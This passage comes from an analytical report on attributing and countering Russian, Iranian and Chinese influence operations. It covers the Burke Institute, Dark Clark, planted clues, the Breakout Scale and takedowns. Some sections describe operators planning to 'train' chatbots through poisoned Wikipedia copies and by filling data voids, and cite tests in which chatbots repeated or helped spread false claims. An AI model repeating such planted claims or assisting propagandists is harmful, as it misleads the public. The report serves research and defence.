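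DFRLab concludes that the evidence is consistent with possible Belarusian state involvement, or with coordination between Russians and Belarusians, and that a definitive attribution would need more intelligence. That caution is justified, because the investigation does not show who paid and the language clues barely help to choose between Belarus and Russia. Most of those clues have the same cause, a person preparing articles on a Russian-language computer. Together they make that nearly certain, but most people in Belarus also speak Russian at home.

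Two accounts with names typed at random, "Dfrerg regsdfg" and "asda dsasd", had published 379 and 229 of the articles. The investigators recovered one account's email address, admin22@admin.com, from a code that the site used to display a profile picture. If the operators used similar addresses on other sites, the corresponding codes may appear there. Finding them could enlarge the cluster, but a made-up address won't identify anyone.

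### The Burke Institute's people in Israel

A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the Burke Institute. They may have known whom they were working for, they may have been hired without knowing, like the Social Research Center's researchers, or they may have founded a genuine but careless institute that later brought in Russian promoters.

The account data makes it unlikely that the promoters were just admirers, because the institute's own Substack account posted replies the promoters had written with ChatGPT. They must have had access to the account or been working with someone who did. But a publicist can have a client's passwords without running the client's organization, and the institute's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. Contracts, bank records or the hosting account could show who ran the institute. Until someone finds such evidence, it would be wrong to call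 these people Russian agents, and there is little reason to publish their names.

### Dark Clark and Politology

Politology, also called La Compania, grew out of the influence operations of the late Wagner founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. Lautman (2026) summarises the evidence about Politology in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*. In February 2026, the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners reported, based on leaked internal documents, that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken over Politology and was continuing its work in Africa and Latin America.

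OpenAI found two reasons to suspect that Politology was behind Dark Clark. The operators claimed credit for actions that others had already linked to Politology, including graffiti in Buenos Aires against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and an invented story that he had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. According to Johnson, they also asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. OpenAI still could not tell whether the two were the same organisation.

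Both clues have other explanations. Dark Clark's operators sometimes took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with, so they might have been a rival claiming Politology's work to impress a sponsor. If Politology's staff would certainly claim these actions and a boastful rival would claim them half the time, the claims would only double the odds that Dark Clark was Politology. A rival might also ask a lot of questions about a more famous competitor, and so might a new contractor.

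Invoices could offer a better test. In July the research group INPACT reported finding bills for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic, but it did not establish whether those accounts had anything to do with Dark Clark. OpenAI, unlike outsiders, may be able to compare the ChatGPT invoices with its payment records. A match would connect leaked documents with account data, and the two are very unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

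Some later accounts left out the uncertainty. In November, the Ukrainian report *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, from BlackSeaNews, said the researchers had found that Politology ran the campaign. The summary of Дубровский's Radio Svoboda article *"Темная Кларк" Кремля* says "Russian special services" invented Mia Clark, although OpenAI named no agency. An investigator who treated these articles as further evidence of a link to Politology or an intelligence agency would be counting OpenAI's report again, without its caveats.

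### What "very likely" means

Many threat-intelligence reports use words for probability that resemble those of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies' official scale gives each term a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% |

Recorded Future expresses different levels of certainty within one report. It says that the 35 American newspapers are "almost certainly" on one server, that Dougan "very likely" runs the network's sites, and that the Alberta Separatist site is "likely" CopyCop's. On the American scale, "likely" allows for a nearly 50% chance that the firm is wrong about the Alberta site.

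It is often unclear how much of a sentence a term like "very likely" covers. "Very likely operated by Dougan with support from the GRU" could mean that Dougan's role is very likely and the GRU's support is known, or that both together are very likely. If Dougan's role, the think tank's support and the GRU's support were each 90% likely given the ones before it, all three together would be about 73% likely, which is "likely" on the scale.

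"High confidence" describes how good the evidence is, not how likely an event is, so an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. DFRLab has high confidence in its clues that Polskanews.org's operators spoke Russian, a much narrower claim than that a government ran the site.

"Consistent with" is the weakest attribution phrase. It means only that a theory doesn't rule out the evidence, which may fit several other theories equally well. Polskanews.org's office hours are consistent with a Belarusian ministry and also with a private company in Minsk that supports the president, so they barely change the odds between those two theories.

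### Planted clues

The risk that an operator planted a clue limits how much even a rare trace can prove. Suppose a Russian think tank's analytics code almost never appears on an unrelated site by accident, but one in 50 hostile operators would paste it in to frame the think tank. If the site's operator is either the think tank or somebody hostile to it, finding the code can multiply the odds that the think tank runs the site by at most 50. Without the risk of planting, the code might have multiplied those odds by thousands.

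The best protection against planted evidence is evidence that a forger would have found hard to make or would have had no reason to hide. Someone trying to frame Russians for Polskanews.org would want people to notice the Russian traces, but ordinary readers couldn't see them, and apparently nobody reported them for more than five years. The operators had also removed some of the files with Russian names. The remaining traces therefore look much more like carelessness than a plant.

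Leaked documents need the same scrutiny. Dark Clark's operators made fake leaks, and a genuine file can be misleading if its author was exaggerating to a superior. Investigators can check whether a leaked file contains details no outsider could have known at the time, such as a domain registered the following week, and whether the payments it lists match someone else's records.

Account data is harder to plant, because a forger would have to imitate a Russian operator for months in prompts they expected nobody to read. An intelligence service could do this, though, and outsiders couldn't detect the forgery.

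### Naming the wrong person

Falsely accusing someone of working for a foreign intelligence service can do more harm than a false cluster link, which researchers can usually correct by removing a site from a list. The accused person can lose a job or a visa, and may be put in danger. An exiled journalist, for example, might be accused of working for the government she fled. The mistake also helps the real operator, who stays hidden and can use it to dismiss accurate findings.

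Secret evidence makes such a mistake harder to correct. If OpenAI wrongly linked a researcher to Russia, she could not examine the logs or show that the account belonged to someone else. The people in the Social Research Center's case were lucky that its operators' reports suggested they were innocent. An investigator who had seen only the center's website and the payments from abroad might have concluded that they were agents.

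It is therefore reasonable to set a higher standard for naming a person than for describing a cluster. The investigator should have at least one piece of evidence that leads directly to that person, check that the other clues don't all come from the same source, and put the accusation to them before publishing. If the evidence is secret, she should say who has seen it and what they concluded. Shared infrastructure and a motive are not enough, because a web designer, a landlord or an unpaid supporter may have both without running the cluster.

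When the evidence doesn't identify the operator, an investigator can still publish a useful finding. DFRLab exposed Polskanews.org's fake contributor and described the traces in enough detail for others to test them, without naming the operator.

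## Measuring reach and acting on a finding

Even when investigators can't name a site's operator, someone has to decide whether to act on the site. That decision depends largely on how many people it reaches and who they are. Exposing a fake newspaper that nobody reads can draw readers to it.

### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve, so they can't easily judge whether it succeeded. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* proposes that they instead record how far its material has spread. Nimmo also worked on Graphika's Peace Data report and has since joined OpenAI, which uses his scale to rate the operations it exposes. In the University of Michigan's online lesson *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, he reduces the problem to asking where a story is spreading and who is picking it up.

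| Category | How far the material has travelled | An operation OpenAI rated at this level |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese accounts on X that attacked OpenAI |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The highest rating in its May 2024 report |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (low end) |
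| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | Bogus Bylines, the Iranian freelance writers |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people repeat it | Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None so far |

An operator can reach Category Two alone by posting the same material to similar audiences on several platforms. Category Three requires other communities to take an interest, and from Category Four upwards a reporter, politician or celebrity has to repeat the story. Nimmo therefore wants journalists and politicians to know that operators target them.

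The scale ranks a story by where it spreads, regardless of how many people see it. A false story that five million people see only on X can't score above Two, while an article that a small newspaper prints and nobody reads can score Four. The Iranian operation is close to the second case. Many of its articles drew few comments or reactions, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

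Most operations rate One or Two. None of the five in OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) rated above Two. The higher ratings in 2026 may mean that operators are getting better, but OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so a few reports can't establish a trend.

### The Burke Institute and Dark Clark

The Burke Institute's promoters posted on five platforms, but their posts typically got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The related Telegram channels had far more followers and probably raised the operation to Category Three. OpenAI doesn't say how many of those followers were real people.

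Fact-checkers debunked one of Dark Clark's videos, the Bolivian government denied one of its recordings, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to its hoax about Peruvian schools. According to Lautman, it was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had reported disrupting. OpenAI found that campaigns aimed at established media had reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

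In these accounts, the evidence of reach comes from the fake recordings, videos and emails, and none comes from the Social Research Center, the elaborate front that published more than 60 articles. The center may have had a longer-term purpose, such as building contacts, but it doesn't seem to be the reason for the operation's high rating.

Fact-checks and denials are useful evidence of reach because fact-checkers prefer stories that are already spreading. But a nervous government may deny a story that hardly anyone has heard, and the denial then raises the story's audience and its rating. Dark Clark's place in Category Five is also debatable. If the Peruvian schools held the events, that would be a concrete action, which Nimmo puts in Category Six, but the evidence that they did comes from the operators.

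### Why views and operators' reports mislead

Operators have reason to exaggerate, as those behind Dark Clark did in their reports to superiors. The Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelganger, works for the Kremlin and has to justify its funding too.

*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files containing the agency's own estimates of views for two stories that Bloomberg attributes to Storm-1516. The agency estimated that a story about President Zelensky buying his mother two flats in the Burj Khalifa got 86 million views, including 10 million from shares by 19 "project contractors". It estimated that a story about Nikol Pashinyan buying a French villa got 10.6 million views, including 2 million from 17 contractors.

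Subtracting the contractors leaves 76 million and 8.6 million views, but a view may mean only that a post appeared on a screen. One person can account for several views, automated accounts may add many more, and some viewers will have seen the story in a post mocking it. One of the agency's staff wrote in a chat that the villa story had forced Pashinyan to refute it, but Pashinyan then won the election decisively.

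Measuring an operation's influence properly would mean comparing what people did with what they would have done without it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that this is the only rigorous way to assess digital influence, and that platform figures are useful only as steps towards it. This is right in principle, but an investigator can almost never find out, for example, what would have happened in Armenia if nobody had published the villa story. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* lists avoiding this problem among the scale's advantages, but even a Category Five rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) also treats the effect on public opinion as an open question, although it accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of campaigns.

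According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the scale also works badly for operations that don't need wide exposure. The paper suggests looking as well at how far fake personas have become part of a community, at conversations between people and AI systems, and at what models have absorbed. The Hanover Institute, whose reports are better suited to chatbots than to human readers, would probably be rated One on the scale no matter how many chatbots cited it.

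### Sites built for search engines and chatbots

The Social Design Agency has made plans for this kind of audience. Bloomberg reviewed 73 of its files from May 2023 to April 2026. One proposal, dated 14 April 2026, was for a copy of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia, which voted on 7 June. Editors would track which pages drew the most readers and add their own material to them, including false claims that a leading politician had committed crimes. The agency hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

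A German project was apparently further along. According to a planning document of 15 January, 200,000 web pages had already been created. The agency's goals included editing 100 articles a month and using them to "train" six AI platforms a month. Editing every page at that rate would take 167 years, so nearly all of them would have to remain filler around a few doctored articles, like the football results on CopyCop's newspapers. The document doesn't name the websites, and outsiders can't check whether the pages exist.

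Most of the files carry no agency logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine. The best independent support comes from old domain records, which the reporters used to confirm that 42 websites visible in screenshots of the operation's publishing system had existed. Almost all of them were on one Russian IP address that also appears in the files. The reporters also found three sites about Armenia, all registered in January, with pages copied from Wikipedia. One copied page omitted the original's references to the breakup of the Soviet Union.

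The files also describe plans for fake think tanks. A site called the World Center for Strategic Studies rewrote articles from established journals. It wrongly reported that a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations had concluded that Europe faced a political and economic crisis. The checks that exposed the Burke Institute's copied work would miss this, because the text is new. An investigator would have to compare the rewritten article's conclusions with those of the original.

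A false page can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. The company may collect the page as training data, which usually takes months to have any effect and mixes it with an enormous amount of other text. Or the chatbot may find the page in a web search while answering a question, which can happen within days. Jacob Rogers of the Wikimedia Foundation doubts that copies of Wikipedia would last, since a copy without many editors soon goes out of date. That should matter less to an operator who needs only a few pages to appear in a search. *Exposing Pravda* (Châtelet, 2025) examines the real Wikipedia as another route for the Pravda network.

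### Do chatbots repeat the claims?

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 replies. In 56 replies (12%), they linked to a Pravda article that spread the claim.

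Later that year Alyukov and colleagues published a test of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the replies repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Kremlin-linked site, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The researchers concluded that the network had not "groomed" the models. They blamed data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that a search finds mostly unreliable ones.

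The two tests differ much less on links (12% against 8%) than on repetition (33% against 5%), and their prompts may explain much of the difference. A third of NewsGuard's prompts asked for help with spreading a falsehood. A chatbot that obeys is too compliant, but it would probably obey even if the Pravda network had never existed. Most people who ask about the news want to know what happened, so the 5% is probably closer to their experience. NewsGuard's figure is more useful for judging what a propagandist could get out of a chatbot.

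Neither figure shows what the Pravda network caused, because its claims also circulated on Telegram, X and Russian state media. Researchers could test this with two sets of equally obscure false claims, one that the network had published and one that it hadn't. If chatbots repeated both sets equally often, the network's publishing would have had no effect. The network can still do harm if the data-void explanation is right, because an operator can look for subjects that no reliable source has covered and fill those gaps on purpose. Inventing a story also creates a void, since no honest page about it exists yet.

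In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) examined the wider question of how often chatbots cite machine-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected 26,266 different sources from the answers. They could read the text of 19,154 sources, and Pangram's detector classified about 16% of these as machine-written.

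| Chatbot | Share of all the sources it cited that the detector classified as machine-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true overall share of cited sources that are machine-written is probably higher than 16%. When tested on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, the detector classified 31% as human-written, though people may have written a few of those. If it missed the same share of the machine-written sources, about 23% of all the cited sources would be machine-written. That is close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% for the web as a whole, so the chatbots may filter out few such pages.

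A machine-written page can be accurate, and the study didn't check whether the pages contained false claims. Its finding that citations were widely spread is more useful for understanding front organisations. The 25 most-cited domains, led by Wikipedia, supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the machine-written sources, and the chatbots cited 59% of domains just once. An unknown site therefore has a realistic chance of an occasional citation, which may be all an operator needs if few other pages answer the question. Allaham and Diakopoulos also cite research finding that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, which would make the data voids worse.

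The study covered only English questions suited to American users. Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that she worried more about smaller languages, because AI companies may have too few specialists who can read them. Armenian would be a sensible language to test next.

### What the networks did next

Platforms, hosting companies and governments can act on a finding in several ways. There is little evidence on how well these work, because researchers can see what a network did after a takedown but not what it would have done without one.

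Public exposure works best against people who have a reputation to lose. Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing within two weeks of a critical article. Anonymous operators mostly carry on. The Burke Institute's site, for example, stayed online and kept posting after OpenAI's report, according to Brandt, and CopyCop added most of its sites after researchers had exposed it. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* describes how Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, kept impersonating organisations on a large scale in 2025 but changed its tactics in the spring. Exposure still helps others act. Meta reviewed the information OpenAI had shared about the Burke Institute and disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram.

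Hosting companies can remove a site in minutes, but they may act too late. The host of the three Armenian sites suspended them on 9 June 2026, two days after the election. Bloomberg doesn't report whether replacements appeared. The agency had proposed using a host in Turkey so that the project wouldn't look Russian, and the host of at least one of the sites had an office there. A foreign host hides the operators better, but it may act on complaints that a Russian host would probably ignore. Other pro-Russian sites that credited pictures to one of the suspended sites, including the Armenian-themed erevan.one, are in Russia and registered with its communications regulator.

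Domain seizures have more legal force but seem to have little lasting effect on the sites. When the US Justice Department seized 32 Doppelganger domains in September 2024, the operators registered new ones the same month, some with the old names and new endings. Replacing 32 ordinary domains costs less than $500. An American warrant also can't compel the registry of another country's domain ending to hand over a domain.

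The documents the department released with the seizures may have hurt the agency more than losing the domains did. They cited minutes that the agency's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, took at meetings. In a leaked chat from December 2024, someone listed questions for "Ilya", including why he had kept notes of closed meetings. The agency's staff also discussed security in 2024, around the time of the earlier leak. But the agency was still drafting projects in April 2026, despite American, British and European sanctions. Doppelganger has reportedly slowed since 2024, and the seizures may have contributed, although the agency may have moved its staff to other work.

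Cutting advertising income should work on content farms, which exist to earn it, but nobody seems to have tracked how many farms close after losing their ads. Less selective advertising companies can replace the ones that leave. The disinformation sites that The Insider and its partners traced in 2026 earned money through AdNow and two similar platforms. AdNow's founder once worked in public relations for Russia's ruling party, so complaining to the company about pro-Russian sites may have little effect. Money from Russian advertising also reached sites that promoted Călin Georgescu in Romania's 2024 presidential election, whose first round the authorities annulled. Fronts with a state sponsor, such as CopyCop, don't need advertising income.

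Account bans slow operators down, but the operators can come back. OpenAI's June 2025 report covers the Iranian operation Storm-2035 in a chapter titled "Recidivist Influence Activity". Bans also affect only the work that operators did with the banned accounts. The Burke Institute could keep publishing because its articles hadn't come from ChatGPT. Operators who are banned repeatedly have a reason to run a model privately, as CopyCop's operators do, and the AI company can then no longer see what they are doing. Watching accounts for a while before closing them can therefore be worthwhile if the operators are doing little harm.

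A search engine or chatbot company can demote a whole network in its results without finding the operator or persuading a host, and the operators may not notice for months. Researchers have tested ways to do this on link data, but there is no good public record of how a real network responded. Demotion can't fill a data void, where no reliable page covers the topic. If a search finds only three pages about a supposed scandal and all three belong to the network, the chatbot needs to answer that it found no reliable source. A reliable source can also publish a page about the claim, which is a strong argument for fact-checking false stories before they become popular.

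### Should AI companies publish every case?

Brandt argues for routine reports by AI companies because they give researchers leads, help other companies act, and build a public record. Meta's action against the Burke Institute's operators supports her argument, as does the Dark Clark case, where fact-checkers had seen the fakes but not connected them.

However, publicising a failed operation gives its operators attention they couldn't get themselves, and may lead people to see foreign trolls behind ordinary disagreement. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, one of which generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The campaign gained little traction and OpenAI rated it Category One. Yet SlashGear headlined its article *OpenAI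 Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, although the article itself explains that the campaign had little success and cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant.

A reader who saw only the headline would have been misled about their neighbours. OpenAI also depends on data centres, so it benefits if the public associates opposition to them with China. That is a good reason to publish enough evidence for others to check the finding, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

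Regular reports would be better than occasional ones. When a company reports only its most striking cases, readers can't tell how common such operations are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that its cases are the most notable and novel the company has found and aren't typical misuse. It came out in September, ten months after the company's previous threat report. A quarterly count of all the operations a company had stopped, with the rating of each, would be more informative and would show readers how minor a Category One campaign was.

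A company could list failed operations in a table with their websites and account names, and write at length only about operations that reached real audiences or used a new method. The Burke Institute would merit a longer account because of its method. Investigators could search the table for servers and email addresses they already know, and reporters would have little reason to write headlines about it.
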